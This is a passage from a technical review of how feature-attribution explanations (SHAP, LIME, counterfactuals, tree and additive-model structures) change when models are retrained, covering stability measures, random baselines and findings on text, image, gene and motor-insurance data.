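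In the example, lactate and earlier admissions each appear in one of the two lists, so each has a variance of 0.5, and the average over all five features is 0.2. The denominator is 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.24, so the score is 1 − 0.2/0.24, about 0.17. When two lists have equal length, the score is also the number of shared features above chance, divided by the maximum possible above chance. Here the lists share two features, chance would give 1.8 and the maximum is 3, so the score is (2 − 1.8)/(3 − 1.8). If the lists were drawn from 50 features instead of five, the same two shared features would give a score of about 0.65.

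Nogueira and colleagues show that their measure equals Fleiss' kappa, a standard statistic for agreement among several raters, when there are only two categories. They adopt its scale, on which values below 0.40 are poor and values above 0.75 excellent, and a formula for confidence intervals. Suppose a developer retrains the hospital model ten times, and age and oxygen saturation rank in the top three every time, lactate eight times and earlier admissions twice. The measure is 0.70, but its 95% interval runs from 0.46 to 0.95, which includes both middling and excellent values. A hundred runs in the same proportions would narrow the interval to between 0.65 and 0.81. The formula assumes independent runs, which is reasonable for new seeds but not for successive updates that share most of their records.

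Random selection is also an easy baseline to beat. If age and oxygen saturation always made the list and the third feature were picked at random from the other three, the true value would be 0.44, which the scale labels "intermediate to good". Some features are so predictive that any competent model would use them, and they raise a developer's score even if the rest of the list is arbitrary.

### Separating the model's variation from the explainer's

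All these measures combine variation from the trained model with variation from the explanation method. SHAP results usually depend on random samples. To estimate what a model would predict without knowing a patient's lactate level, common versions of SHAP fill in lactate values from a set of background records, often 100, and average the predictions. A different set of records gives a somewhat different estimate, so two explanations of the same trained model can differ.

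Hwang and colleagues use two seeds to separate variation caused by the model from variation caused by the explainer. The model seed controls training and the choice of settings, and the explainer seed controls which background records SHAP uses. They measure model-induced variation by changing the model seed while keeping the explainer seed fixed, and explainer-induced variation by keeping one trained model and changing the explainer seed. Each test uses five runs, which give ten pairs of explanations for every person in the test set.

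The study used four public datasets and five kinds of model: decision trees, random forests, gradient-boosted trees, a simple neural network and FT-Transformer, a transformer for tabular data. Pairs of explanations were compared by Euclidean distance, top-3 Jaccard distance (1 minus the overlap) and 1 minus rank-biased overlap. The table shows which source usually produced more variation. Its last column shows how often the top three features differed between two SHAP runs on the same FT-Transformer model, with 100 randomly chosen background records.

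| Dataset | Records | Features | Larger source | Top three changed, model fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 988 | 16 | Model | 28% |
| Diabetes | 392 | 8 | Model | 30% |
| ACS Income | 45,960 | 8 | Explainer | 24% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 45,000 | 10 | Explainer | 49% |

The pattern makes sense, because more training records make the model more stable but don't stabilize an explanation that still relies on 100 background records. However, four datasets are too few to establish that size is the cause, and some models on the small datasets were exceptions. On German Credit, some of the variation that appears to come from the model may also come from SHAP, because 16 features have too many combinations for SHAP to try them all, and the explainer seed does not fully control which ones it samples.

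The results suggest that a hospital with hundreds of thousands of records can start with a check that needs little computation. It can rerun SHAP on the old model with several background samples and see whether the feature ranking varies even without retraining.

Using more background records reduces the problem but takes more computing time. On Give Me Some Credit, raising the number from 100 to 1,600 cut the rate of top-three changes from 49% to 19%. Even with 100 records, explaining the 9,000 test cases once took about 24 hours on one graphics processor.

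### Two random baselines

Hwang and colleagues set a stricter standard for rankings than unrelated lists by using the Mallows model, which generates random variations on one shared ranking. The probability of a variation is proportional to *q* raised to the number of feature pairs it puts in the opposite order, with *q* between 0.3 and 0.5. At *q* = 0.4, swapping two neighbouring features gives a ranking 0.4 times as likely as the shared ranking. For each of several values of *q*, they averaged the distance between pairs of variations, then used the lowest average as a threshold.

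For Euclidean distance they divided a fixed total attribution *T* at random among the features, using a Dirichlet distribution, which generates random shares that add up to 1. On average a share *ρ* of the total goes to the *r* most important features, and a larger *κ* keeps the random divisions closer to that average. Let *H* be the sum of the squared average shares, which are equal among the top *r* features and equal among the rest. The typical distance between two divisions is then

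$$T\sqrt{\frac{2(1-H)}{\kappa+1}},\qquad H=\frac{(1-\rho)^2}{d-r}+\frac{\rho^2}{r}$$

They set *T* to 0.4 and *r* to a third of the features, rounded down. They tried several values of *ρ* and *κ* and again took the lowest result as the threshold.

The explanations looked stable when measured by Euclidean distance, since the share of comparisons above the threshold rounded to 0% for every dataset and model. But 24% to 49% of the FT-Transformer comparisons were above the threshold when measured by top-3 Jaccard distance (see the table).

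The thresholds partly explain the contrast. For ten features, the formula puts the Euclidean threshold at 0.125, nearly a third of the total attribution. The Jaccard threshold is below the smallest possible change to a list of three, so any change exceeds it. The mortality example would exceed only the Jaccard threshold. With its attributions rescaled to total 0.4, its Euclidean distance is 0.065, under the five-feature threshold of 0.084, but earlier admissions rose from last place to second, which changes the top three.

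The raw counts are more persuasive because they don't depend on a threshold. On Give Me Some Credit, 42.9% of pairs of SHAP runs for the same applicant and the same FT-Transformer model gave different most important features. Choosing background records that better represented the full dataset lowered this only to 32.0%. On German Credit and Diabetes the figure was about 4% to 7%, so most changes there were lower in the ranking. Hwang and colleagues suggest that many features had small, similar attributions, so slight fluctuations could reorder them.

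Explanations also varied for confident predictions. The researchers compared people whose predicted probability was at least 0.9 or at most 0.1 with people whose probability was between 0.4 and 0.6. Explanations generally varied more in the uncertain group, but on Give Me Some Credit they varied more in the confident group for several kinds of model. One German Credit applicant had a predicted 94% chance of being a bad risk, yet no feature made the top three in more than three of five SHAP runs, and the loan amount ranked anywhere from first to sixth. This applicant was an extreme case. The median applicant had three features that made the top three in at least four of the five runs.

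A developer can make SHAP more repeatable by replacing the background records with a fixed summary, but the explanations may then differ consistently from a reference that uses all the training records. One common summary groups the training records into clusters and uses a typical point from each. For a decision tree on Give Me Some Credit, 89% of the explanations computed this way had a different top three from the reference, compared with 6% when the background was 100 randomly chosen records. The clustered background defines a different average to compare the person with, so it is not exactly wrong, but its repeatability is no evidence that it matches the reference.

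### Following a series of versions

Pairwise comparisons do not use the order in which versions appeared. Ostrowski, Kaczmarek-Majer and Alonso-Moral (2026), in *Consistency of Explanations in Evolving Supervised Learning Contexts*, propose a temporal consistency index that does. For one feature, let *F*ₜ be a summary of its attributions at time *t*, such as the median over patients. A moving average that also follows recent trends forecasts each value from the earlier ones. The index depends on the forecast errors *r*ₜ, divided by the typical spread of the series:

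$$\mathrm{TCI}=1-\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=2}^{T}\frac{r_t^2}{\tau^2+r_t^2}$$

Here *T* is the number of time points and τ sets how large an error must be to count heavily. A value near 1 means the attributions changed predictably, and the individual terms show when they did not.

Ostrowski and colleagues tested the index only on simulated data with three variables. They trained a boosted-tree model and a neural network once, then explained the models' predictions for nine later batches without retraining. The data shifted at known times, and the index dipped at those times, but it was responding to changes in the data rather than in the models.

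The formula also has drawbacks for a reviewer of retrained models. Because it divides by the spread of the series, an attribution that moves between 0.200 and 0.202 scores the same as one that follows the same pattern between 0.1 and 0.3. It does not penalize steady drift, because the moving average comes to predict it. And a hospital that retrains every six months would have only ten data points after five years. The index could flag particular updates for someone to check, but it is not yet a measure of explanation stability.

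### What a test report should state

A report should first state whether the developer varied the seed, the records, the settings or some combination. It should also state how the developer chose SHAP's background records. If each version's background records come from its own training data, a new data batch changes the explainer along with the model, and the two-seed protocol no longer separates their effects. Using one saved background set for every version avoids this.

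The number of runs matters more than the number of comparisons. Five runs on 9,000 people give 90,000 pairs of explanations, but the ten pairs for each person all come from the same five runs. An uncertainty interval for how much retraining changes explanations should therefore come from resampling whole runs. An average can also hide separate groups of runs, like the two Bensmail found by clustering, so the report should show the spread as well.

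The developer should choose the measure, and the length of any list being compared, before seeing the results. Nogueira and colleagues repeat a warning that, with so many measures available, researchers may pick the one that makes their method look most stable, perhaps unintentionally. The measure should match what users see. Top-*k* overlap suits a list of risk factors, sign agreement suits a display that shows directions, and the share of counterfactuals that still work after retraining suits a display that gives advice. For an additive model, the developer can also measure the distance between the curves. The developer should report the result alongside the value expected by chance and the value from rerunning SHAP on a single fixed model.

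For the hospital, a sufficient entry might record that the developer retrained the model ten times on the same records with new seeds, explained the same patients each time using one saved background set, and compared the top three features in the whole-model ranking. It might then report a chance-corrected stability of 0.70, with a 95% interval from 0.46 to 0.95, and note that ten SHAP runs on one fixed model, each with a different background sample, all gave the same top three. A reviewer could tell from this that the variation came from the model rather than from SHAP, and could reasonably ask for more runs before accepting the ranking as stable.

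## What repeated-training experiments have found

Researchers have run tests like the hospital's on text, images, patient records and gene data. They usually find that neural networks trained with different seeds are about equally accurate but give noticeably different explanations. The apparent size of the difference depends heavily on the measure used. A few kinds of model barely change with the seed, but their explanations can still change when a developer alters a setting or collects new data.

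### Text classifiers

Some early evidence comes from text classifiers with attention, a component that gives each word a weight and combines the words in proportion to their weights. People often read the most heavily weighted words as the model's reasons. In *On Model Stability as a Function of Random Seed*, Madhyastha and Jain (2019) trained convolutional and recurrent networks ten times each on several datasets, including film reviews, news articles and hospital notes, changing only the random seed. On average, 40–60% of the most important words differed between seeds. In one example, two networks confidently gave a text the same correct label but attended to completely different words.

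This is still better than chance. Madhyastha and Jain compared lists of the most important 20% of words in each text, and two random lists of that length would differ in about 80% of their entries. The networks therefore agreed on part of the evidence, but a reader who saw only one list could not tell which part.

Explanations based on gradients also varied between seeds, as attention did. So did those from LIME, a method that alters the input many times, fits a small linear model to the network's outputs and uses that model's weights as the explanation. Madhyastha and Jain repeated the attention tests on three datasets with 100 seeds and saw similar patterns.

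Accuracy sometimes varied between seeds too. For the convolutional networks, its standard deviation was 0.23 percentage points on news articles but 2.26 points on hospital notes about diabetes, where attention was especially unstable. Explanations for the hospital notes may have differed partly because some of the networks were less accurate. The news articles are a better test because accuracy was nearly constant, and LIME's explanations varied there too.

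### Telling models apart by their explanations

Watson, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Al Moubayed (2021), in *Agree to Disagree*, asked whether a simple classifier could tell which of two trained models had produced an explanation. They computed both models' attributions for the same test images and trained a logistic regression to name the source. If the explanations are indistinguishable, the classifier is right half the time. With *M* as the classifier's accuracy for models *a* and *b*, and α as the number of pairs compared, they define consistency as

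$$C=1-\frac{1}{\alpha}\sum_{(a,b)}2\,\bigl|M_{(a,b)}-0.5\bigr|$$

A consistency of 1 means the classifier can only guess, and 0 means it is always right. Watson and colleagues trained models on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and on 77,483 chest X-rays labelled for oedema (excess fluid). They varied the seed, the order of the training data or, in some networks, the dropout rate. The table gives the results for SHAP.

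| Model | Images | Accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | Digits | 94.1% | 0.94 |
| Simple neural network | Digits | 98.1% | 0.07 |
| Convolutional network | Digits | 99.0% | 0.07 |
| ResNet18, a deeper network | Digits | 99.4% | 0.00 |
| Ensemble of ten ResNets | Digits | 99.1% | 0.22 |
| DenseNet-121 | Chest X-rays | 75.7% | 0.33 |
| Ensemble of three DenseNets | Chest X-rays | 80.8% | 0.34 |

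The paper's abstract contrasts 33% for neural networks with 94% for support vector machines, but the first figure comes from X-rays and the second from digits. The gap is wider on digits alone. The X-ray networks may have scored higher than the digit networks because they all started from the same pretrained weights, whereas the digit networks started from random ones. The X-ray result also comes from only a handful of trained networks.

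The support vector machine's score is less impressive than it looks, because it is closer to a test of repeatability than of stability under a hospital update. Fitting a support vector machine is a convex problem, so there are no separate local minima for different runs to settle in, and the same records should produce essentially the same model whatever the seed. New patients could still change the model, but this experiment did not add any.

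Consistency can also be 0 when two models' explanations are nearly identical. Suppose their attributions match except at one corner pixel, which always gets 0 from the first model and 0.01 from the second. The classifier can identify the source every time from that pixel alone, so the consistency is 0, although a radiologist would not notice the difference. With hundreds of pixels, the classifier can easily find small but regular differences. The measure can also miss a large change. If two models produced the same collection of explanations but assigned them to different patients, the classifier could not tell the models apart and the consistency would be 1.

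Some of the differences were large enough to see when Watson and colleagues overlaid them on three sample X-rays. Some fell on the lungs and heart, which would concern a physician who had approved the old version's reasons. Others fell on the background, which suggests that each network had picked up its own irrelevant patterns.

Watson and colleagues' score of 0.33 cannot be compared directly with the heat-map overlaps that Elangovan and Ting reported for chest X-rays. A small, regular shift barely lowers an overlap in area, but it can reduce Watson and colleagues' score to zero.

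### Was it the model or the explainer?

Watson and colleagues attribute the variation to the models. In one check, they measured how well each explanation predicted the change in a model's output when they altered its input. The results correlated only weakly with consistency (0.4), so poor explanations did not seem to be the cause. Explaining one fixed model repeatedly, as Hwang and colleagues did with their separate explainer seeds, would be a more direct check. However, purely random noise in SHAP would tend to make the two sets of explanations harder for the classifier to tell apart, so it is an unlikely reason for such low scores.

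They also compared the networks' internal activity and found that convolutional networks with different seeds were very similar in their final layers but not in their earlier ones. This fits with the networks having similar outputs but different explanations, since SHAP and integrated gradients depend on everything between the input and the output.

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train to break a language model's internal activity into features that people can read. If two autoencoders trained with different random seeds find different features in the same language model, the variation comes entirely from the autoencoders, because the language model has not changed. That would be a reason to distrust any single list of features, but it would not show that retraining the language model changes how it works.

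### Does a stricter accuracy limit help?

Apicella and colleagues found that, on images, keeping only the most accurate networks did little to make their explanations agree. They tested ten limits, from 0.1 to 3 percentage points below the best model in each pool of 100 networks, and the share of top features that pairs of networks had in common was nearly the same at every limit. The networks' explanations differed even though their accuracy had a standard deviation of only 0.2 to 0.5 points. The pattern was similar for four attribution methods, including integrated gradients and a method that covers parts of the input and records how the output changes.

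Predictions also varied. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, as many as half of the test images got different labels from at least two networks within the limit. On pictures of clothing, the figure was usually below 20%. These percentages tend to grow with the number of networks, because an image counts even if only one network labels it differently. This disagreement matters here because Apicella and colleagues compared explanations only when both networks predicted the same class. In a hospital, that would leave out the patients whose risk group changed and who therefore need a new explanation.

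The same study gives some idea of how many runs a developer needs. Apicella and colleagues repeatedly drew smaller pools from their results and estimated what fraction of models fell within the limit. The estimate's typical standard deviation was 0.097 with 10 models and 0.032 with 100. This fraction does not measure explanation stability, but its variability is a reason not to read much into small differences between ten-seed experiments.

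### One group of explanations or several?

*EvoXplain* found two groups on public income data, which suggests that training can arrive at two distinct mechanisms, each with its own reasons. If so, a reviewer could ask which mechanism a new version of the model uses. This claim depends on the grouping procedure, which Bensmail (2026) describes in its current form in *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels*.

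The procedure trains many models on the same split of the data and averages each model's attributions over the same set of people. Each model then has one list of numbers, which the procedure scales to a length of 1 so that only the proportions matter. Next, an algorithm called k-means divides the lists into *k* groups, placing each list with the group whose average is nearest. The procedure tries every *k* from 2 to 8 and scores each division by its silhouette. For one list, let *a* be its average distance from the others in its group and *b* its average distance from the lists in the nearest other group. Its silhouette is

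$$s=\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

A silhouette value near 1 means the list is much closer to its own group than to any other, and a value near 0 means it lies on the border between two groups. The procedure keeps the division with the highest average silhouette if that average is at least 0.15. Otherwise it reports one group. It also rejects a division if a group has fewer than two members, or if two groups' averages have a cosine similarity above 0.99.

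Entropy then describes how evenly the models are spread among the groups. If *w*ⱼ is the share of models in group *j*,

$$H=-\sum_j w_j\log_2 w_j$$

Entropy is 0 for a single group and 1 for two groups of equal size. It is 0.92 for a split of one-third to two-thirds and 0.97 for a split of two-fifths to three-fifths, and the income groups were in this range. *EvoXplain* found only one group for a neural network trained on breast-cancer data.

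Both results are weaker evidence than they seem. Suppose the explanations from many runs are evenly spaced along a line. By the formula above, cutting the line in the middle gives an average silhouette of about 0.63, compared with 0.59 for three equal pieces and lower values for more pieces. The procedure would therefore report two groups with an entropy of 1, although the runs form one continuous population. High entropy shows that k-means divided the runs into groups of similar size, which it would also do with a single long cloud of points.

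The procedure can also report a single group when the explanations have little in common. If they varied equally in ten unrelated directions, for example, the best two-way split would have a silhouette of only about 0.06, too low to count as two groups. Bensmail now warns about this and adds a second measure, the length of the average of all the scaled lists. It is 1 when every list has the same proportions and close to 0 when the lists point in unrelated directions. Without such a measure, the breast-cancer result does not show that the networks gave the same reasons.

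The income results in *EvoXplain* include cosine similarities between 0.90 and 1.00, but the paper never defines the column labels, "CosMin" and "CosMean", so it is unclear what the values compare. If they compare runs within a group, each group is compact, which is some support for two mechanisms. If they compare the two groups' averages, the groups are nearly the same, and calling them separate mechanisms would be an exaggeration. Even then, users might notice a change, since the mortality example had a cosine similarity of 0.95 but different top three features.

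Two groups appeared in every split, so they are unlikely to be a fluke, but a single elongated cloud of points could also produce this result. A better test would place all 200 runs along the line between the two groups' averages and look for a gap. Even a clear gap would show only that the attributions differ, which Apicella and colleagues caution is not conclusive evidence of different causal mechanisms. The income experiment is good evidence that the seed affects the explanation, but not that there are exactly two kinds of explanation.

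### When a setting decides the explanation

Bensmail applied a test of this kind to logistic regression and found that the groups were two ends of a continuous range. The models distinguished tumours from normal tissue using data on 1,000 genes from The Cancer Genome Atlas, a large public collection. Bensmail split the patients into training and test sets in 100 ways and fitted 100 models to each split, varying only the strength of the ridge penalty, for 10,000 models in all. This kind of regression has a single best solution for given data and penalty, so the seed does not affect the result.

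Different genes ranked highly in strongly and weakly penalised models. *HMGCS2* was among the top 50 genes for strongly penalised models in 73 of the 100 divisions and for weakly penalised models in none. *CCK* was in the top 50 for strongly penalised models in 2 divisions and for weakly penalised models in 87. With LIME, k-means found two groups in all 100 divisions, and a single penalty strength separated them in 98.

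Bensmail points out that k-means would find a clean threshold on any path that changes steadily with the penalty, so this one does not prove that there are two kinds of model. To see how sudden the change was, Bensmail measured each model's position between the average explanations at the two ends. The middle 80% of the change spanned a thousandfold difference in penalty strength, compared with about tenfold for a simulated switch and about ten-thousandfold for a perfectly even change, so the real change was gradual. The number of groups also depended on the explanation method. SHAP gave three groups in 56 divisions, two in 19 and four or more in 25. Bensmail therefore declines to say how many groups there are.

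The developer may not realise there was a choice. The default penalty in scikit-learn, a popular Python library, put the model in the weakly penalised group in every division. The library's automatic search tries ten penalty strengths, some on each side of the threshold, so small differences in test performance can determine which genes appear in the explanation. One fixed setting that other researchers have used fell in the strongly penalised group in 26 divisions and the weakly penalised group in the other 74.

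Bensmail treats all these models as equally good because their accuracy differed by less than one percentage point, but that margin is wide here. Average accuracy was 98.4%, so a model one point worse would make about 60% more errors. The strongly penalised models were more accurate by 0.21 points on average, about an eighth of the average error rate, and they did better in 96 of the 100 divisions. Accuracy was therefore a reason to prefer them, though a developer who looked at a single test set could easily miss it.

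Researchers often respond to this variation by averaging the explanations from several settings. Bensmail simulated this and found that the averaged list of the top 50 genes shared 41 with the closest individual model. Which model was closest depended mostly on where the researcher had centred the range of settings, so the apparent consensus largely reflected an arbitrary choice. *HMGCS2* appeared in none of the 50 simulated reports that used a conventional range.

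### Different seeds and different patients

Two other experiments on the same tumour data show that the effect of the seed depends on the kind of model. When Bensmail trained gradient-boosted trees with different seeds, the explanations concentrated around one pattern, even though each seed gave a different model. This is consistent with the reversals that Caraker and colleagues found between correlated features, because two genes can swap ranks while the overall proportions of a long list stay nearly the same.

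Most of the neural networks also agreed with one another, but in a minority the signs of the attributions were reversed. Some of these reversals could have arisen because the experiments used SHAP to explain the tumour score rather than the predicted probability. A network with two outputs gives one score for "tumour" and one for "normal", and its predicted probability depends only on the difference between them. Suppose a gene's activity rises by 1, which lowers the tumour score by 1 and the normal score by 3. The probability of a tumour goes up, but the attribution for the tumour score is negative. Another network could make identical predictions by raising the tumour score by 2 and leaving the normal score unchanged, and its attribution would be positive. A reversed sign therefore does not by itself prove that a network used the gene in the opposite way.

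Changing the patients had a much larger effect. Bensmail reconstructed a published method for finding biomarkers, which are measurable signs of a disease, and refitted it to 20 resamples of the original patients. Averaging the 20 models' explanations gave a list of 50 genes, the kind of list a paper might report. The model that matched this list most closely had only 23 of those genes in its top 50, and no gene on the list was in every model's top 50.

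Such a comparison could be misleading, because each model is normally explained on its own test patients, and different patients have different explanations. Bensmail therefore also compared pairs of models on the patients their test sets shared. The explanations still disagreed, so the difference came from the models. This experiment is more relevant than a change of seed to a hospital that refits its model on a new batch of records, but it probably exaggerates the problem, because the gene study used far more features than a typical mortality model.

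### Counterfactuals that stop working

Retraining can also invalidate advice based on counterfactuals. These usually make the smallest change that alters the prediction, so they tend to place the patient just across the decision boundary. Suppose a model classifies patients as low risk if they score below 0.50, and the suggested change would lower a patient's score to 0.49. If a retrained model scores the altered record at 0.51, the advice fails, even though the two scores differ by only 0.02.

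The evidence is thin. For a bachelor's thesis at Leiden University, *Evaluating Counterfactual Robustness Across Independently Trained Predictive Models*, Emekçi (2026) trained five gradient-boosted models on records of diabetes patients from American hospitals, changing only the random seed. Emekçi generated counterfactuals with DiCE, a widely used tool, and tested whether those made for one model still worked on the others; 65% did. The suggested changes were more consistent across models in direction (0.81) and size (0.85) than in which features they altered (0.51).

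The 0.65 figure is the most informative because it comes from testing the same altered record on another model, so randomness in DiCE cannot lower it. The 0.51 figure is harder to interpret because DiCE is designed to produce varied suggestions, and two runs on a single model might also have picked different features. Emekçi calculated confidence intervals by resampling patients but not models, so they do not reflect how much the results might change with five different seeds.

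Some counterfactuals would not be useful even if they stayed valid after retraining. The thesis gives the example of reducing a patient's number of previous hospital stays, which nobody can do. For changes a patient can make, the hospital can at least check whether old advice still holds by running the altered record through the new model before a nurse repeats the advice.

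## Whether interpretable models are more stable

Most of the models in these experiments were neural networks or boosted trees, which nobody can read directly. If a hospital uses a short decision tree or an additive model instead, it no longer has to run SHAP, which removes the variation caused by the explainer. But refitting can still produce a different tree or different curves. Even if Rudin is right that an accurate readable model often exists, there may be several, and the next refit may produce a different one.

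### Why decision trees change

The usual algorithm for growing a decision tree picks the best first question, divides the patients by their answers, and repeats the process within each group. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients died. Of the 200 with high lactate, 60 died, and of the 200 with low oxygen saturation, 59 died. A common criterion is Gini impurity, which is 2*p*(1 − *p*) for a group in which a share *p* died, and the algorithm picks the question that lowers the average impurity most. Lactate lowers it by 0.020 and oxygen saturation by 0.019, so lactate becomes the first question. If 61 of the patients with low oxygen saturation had died instead of 59, with the same total number of deaths, oxygen saturation would have lowered it by 0.021 and become the first question instead.

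When the first question changes, everything below it can change too, because each branch now contains different patients. Once the tree has split on oxygen saturation, a question about lactate may add little, so it may move far down the tree or disappear. The structure can stay the same through many small changes in the data, then change abruptly when two questions swap places.

An accuracy test can easily miss this, as it would have with the tree that Breiman regrew after removing 2–3% of the training data.

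In an example from *Improving Stability in Decision Tree Models*, Bertsimas and Digalakis (2023) grew a tree on half of the training records for sarcoma, a type of cancer, then regrew it on all of them, choosing the settings afresh each time. The first tree was four levels deep and used five features, while the second was two levels deep and used two. To measure the difference, they matched each path through one tree with a path through the other, then added up the differences in feature ranges and predicted labels. The distance between the trees was 11.2% of the maximum possible, which is large for this measure, since trees whose thresholds differ by half a feature's range on average are about 12.5% apart.

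Bertsimas and Digalakis then looked for more stable trees in six medical datasets. They grew one collection of trees on an initial batch of records and a second on the full data. They compared the most accurate tree in the second collection with the one closest, on average, to the first collection. The closest tree was 38% nearer to the earlier trees than the most accurate one was, but its AUC was 0.763 instead of 0.800. Even so, in three of the six datasets, the more stable tree had a higher average AUC than a tree tuned by standard cross-validation, the usual method.

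The steadier trees' lists of main features were only slightly more stable than those of the most accurate trees. Over ten random divisions of the data, an average of 7.3 different features reached the top three, compared with 7.7 for the most accurate trees. Perfect agreement would give three. Random forests average many trees and are much harder to read, but their explanations were more stable by this measure, with fewer different features in the top three and less variation in importance scores.

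A tree can also be stable because it has learned very little. In *Optimal Survival Trees* (2020), trees trained on 100 or 200 observations were more stable than trees trained on 500, but less accurate.

### Why regression coefficients move

A new seed does not change the coefficients of an ordinary linear regression, but new records do, and correlation between features makes the changes larger. The variance of the estimated coefficient of feature *j* is

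$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat w_j)=\frac{\sigma^2}{n\,s_j^2\,(1-R_j^2)}$$

Here σ² is the variance of the noise, *n* is the number of patients, *s*²ⱼ is the feature's variance and *R*²ⱼ is the share of that variance that the other features can predict. If the model has two features with a correlation of 0.9, *R*²ⱼ is 0.81. The variance of each estimated coefficient is then 5.3 times what it would be without correlation, and the standard error is 2.3 times as large.

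The two errors tend to offset each other, as in the dose example. If both features are measured in standard deviations and have correlation ρ, then

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat w_1+\hat w_2)=\frac{2\sigma^2}{n(1+\rho)},\qquad \operatorname{Var}(\hat w_1-\hat w_2)=\frac{2\sigma^2}{n(1-\rho)}$$

At a correlation of 0.9, the variance of the difference is 19 times that of the sum. Most patients' predictions depend mainly on the sum, so they barely change when the model is refitted.

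Regressions with fewer features are easier to read, but Bertsimas and Digalakis cite a 2011 result by Xu and others that these regressions are less stable. Settings matter too. In Bensmail's logistic regressions, the strength of the penalty largely determined which genes ranked highly.

### Structural and predictive stability

Structural stability is how little a model's internal form changes on retraining, and predictive stability is how little its individual predictions change. For additive models, Côté and Côté (2026), in *Quantifying structural stability of transparent models for general insurance pricing*, connect the two with a measure of how far the curves move. They consider models of the form

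$$g(\hat y)=\beta_0+\sum_j f_j(x_j)+\sum_{j<k} f_{jk}(x_j,x_k)$$

Each *f*ⱼ is a curve for one feature, each *f*ⱼₖ is a surface for a pair of features, and β₀ is the intercept. The function *g* sets the scale on which the terms add up. Côté and Côté use the logarithm, so a 0.10 rise in a curve increases the prediction by about 10.5%.

Their Mean Squared Shape function distance (MSS) compares every curve and surface before and after retraining. With *n* records, and with *m* running over all the curves and surfaces,

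$$\mathrm{MSS}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_m\bigl[f_m^{\text{post}}(x_i)-f_m^{\text{pre}}(x_i)\bigr]^2$$

A term that only one version includes counts as zero in the other. The square root, RMSS, is on the same scale as the logarithm of the prediction. Breaking the sum down by feature or by record shows where the structure changed. Both versions must use the same reference category for each categorical feature. Otherwise the curves could differ only because one version measures regional differences from Brussels and the other from Antwerp.

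If the intercept and all the curves and surfaces stay the same, every prediction stays the same, because the model uses nothing else. Small changes to the curves and surfaces also have a limited effect. The root-mean-square change in the score, apart from the intercept, can't exceed √*K* times the RMSS, where *K* is the number of terms.

But a model's structure can change even when its predictions don't. In the example of the two equal doses, suppose each dose has a standard deviation of 1 and refitting changes the weights from (1, 0) to (0, 1). The predictions stay the same, but the first dose's line goes flat and the second's becomes steep. Each change adds 1 to the MSS, for a total of 2.

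The MSS leaves out the intercept. If β₀ rose by 0.10 and nothing else changed, every prediction would go up by about 10.5% while the MSS stayed at zero. Leaving it out is reasonable when comparing reasons, since a uniform increase doesn't change why one patient scores higher than another. But a developer should report the intercept separately, because it affects which patients cross a fixed risk threshold.

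The RMSS is also closely related to explanation stability. In an additive model with centred curves and no pairwise interactions, common versions of SHAP assign each feature the height of its curve at the patient's value. The RMSS is then the root-mean-square Euclidean distance between the old and new explanations.

### Stability in motor insurance

Côté and Côté tested four kinds of model on three public motor-insurance datasets: *norauto* (183,999 policyholders, 4 features), the Belgian *beMTPL97* (163,212 policyholders, 11 features) and *pg15training* (100,021 policyholders, 13 features). On each dataset, they predicted claim frequency, average claim size and total cost.

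Their generalised linear model (GLM), which actuaries traditionally use, has a straight line for each numerical feature. The generalised additive model (GAM) replaces the lines with smooth curves called splines. An explainable boosting machine (EBM) builds step-shaped curves from many small trees and adds selected pairs of features. XGBoost, a widely used form of gradient boosting, combines deeper trees and can't be read directly.

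The datasets have no dates, so Côté and Côté simulated an update by randomly setting aside 30% of the records as the "new" batch. They used 70% of each batch for training, so the old model trained on 49% of all the records and the new one on 70%, including all of the old model's training records. This tests the effect of adding records from the same population, usually along with newly chosen settings. It does not test real drift, and the paper reports no repeated splits. The table shows the results for claim frequency, where a lower deviance (a measure of prediction error) is better.

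| Dataset | Model | Structural distance (RMSS) | Average change in prediction | Deviance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *norauto* | GLM | 0.042 | 2.3% | 0.2696 |
| *norauto* | EBM | 0.032 | 2.4% | 0.2775 |
| *norauto* | XGBoost | n/a | 2.7% | 0.2698 |
| Belgian | GLM | 0.021 | 1.7% | 0.5371 |
| Belgian | GAM | 0.159 | 3.2% | 0.5368 |
| Belgian | EBM | 0.108 | 6.1% | 0.5346 |
| Belgian | XGBoost | n/a | 7.5% | 0.5327 |
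| *pg15training* | GLM | 0.063 | 4.1% | 0.5032 |
| *pg15training* | GAM | 4.165 | 5.3% | 0.4915 |
| *pg15training* | EBM | 0.143 | 10.6% | 0.4864 |
| *pg15training* | XGBoost | n/a | 8.5% | 0.4911 |

There is no GAM for *norauto* because all its features are categorical, which makes the GAM the same as the GLM.

On the Belgian data, the GLM had the most stable structure, followed by the EBM and then the GAM, although all three are interpretable. The order was the same for claim size and total cost. The GLM's deviance for claim frequency was only 0.8% higher than XGBoost's, so choosing the GLM for its stability would sacrifice little accuracy there. On *pg15training*, the EBM's deviance was 3.3% lower than the GLM's, which is a stronger reason to accept some change in its structure between retrainings.

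On the Belgian data, the GAM's curves changed more than the EBM's, but its predictions changed only about half as much as the EBM's did. Nearly all of the GAM's structural change came from one feature, the age of the car, and was concentrated among very old cars, where few records constrained the spline. The EBM's changes were spread over many features, and most of the feature pairs that contributed heavily appeared in only one of its two versions.

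Squaring the differences gives extreme records a lot of weight. On *pg15training* the GAM had an RMSS of 4.165, and a change of that size on a log scale would multiply or divide a prediction by about 64. Yet the average prediction changed by only 5.3%. A few extreme records must dominate the score, and curves that moved in opposite directions may also contribute. A developer should also report the median change or show the curves.

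Côté and Côté could not calculate the structural distance for XGBoost, because trees more than two levels deep can combine three or more features in ways that don't reduce to single-feature curves and pairwise interactions. Their study therefore can't show whether a readable model has a more stable structure than an unreadable one. They could compare only the two models' predictions, and XGBoost's changed less than the EBM's in five of the nine combinations of dataset and target, including all three on *pg15training*. Researchers could compare the models' explanations by computing SHAP values for both on the log scale, with the same background records.

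### Anchoring the new model and fixing its settings

The study also tested two ways of limiting the changes. One of them, sequential modelling, starts the new fit from the old model's predictions, so the new fit only has to learn a correction. This cut the EBM's RMSS by about half or more in eight of the nine combinations, and it reduced the change in predictions by 31% to 88% for both the EBM and XGBoost. The deviance usually rose by less than 1%.

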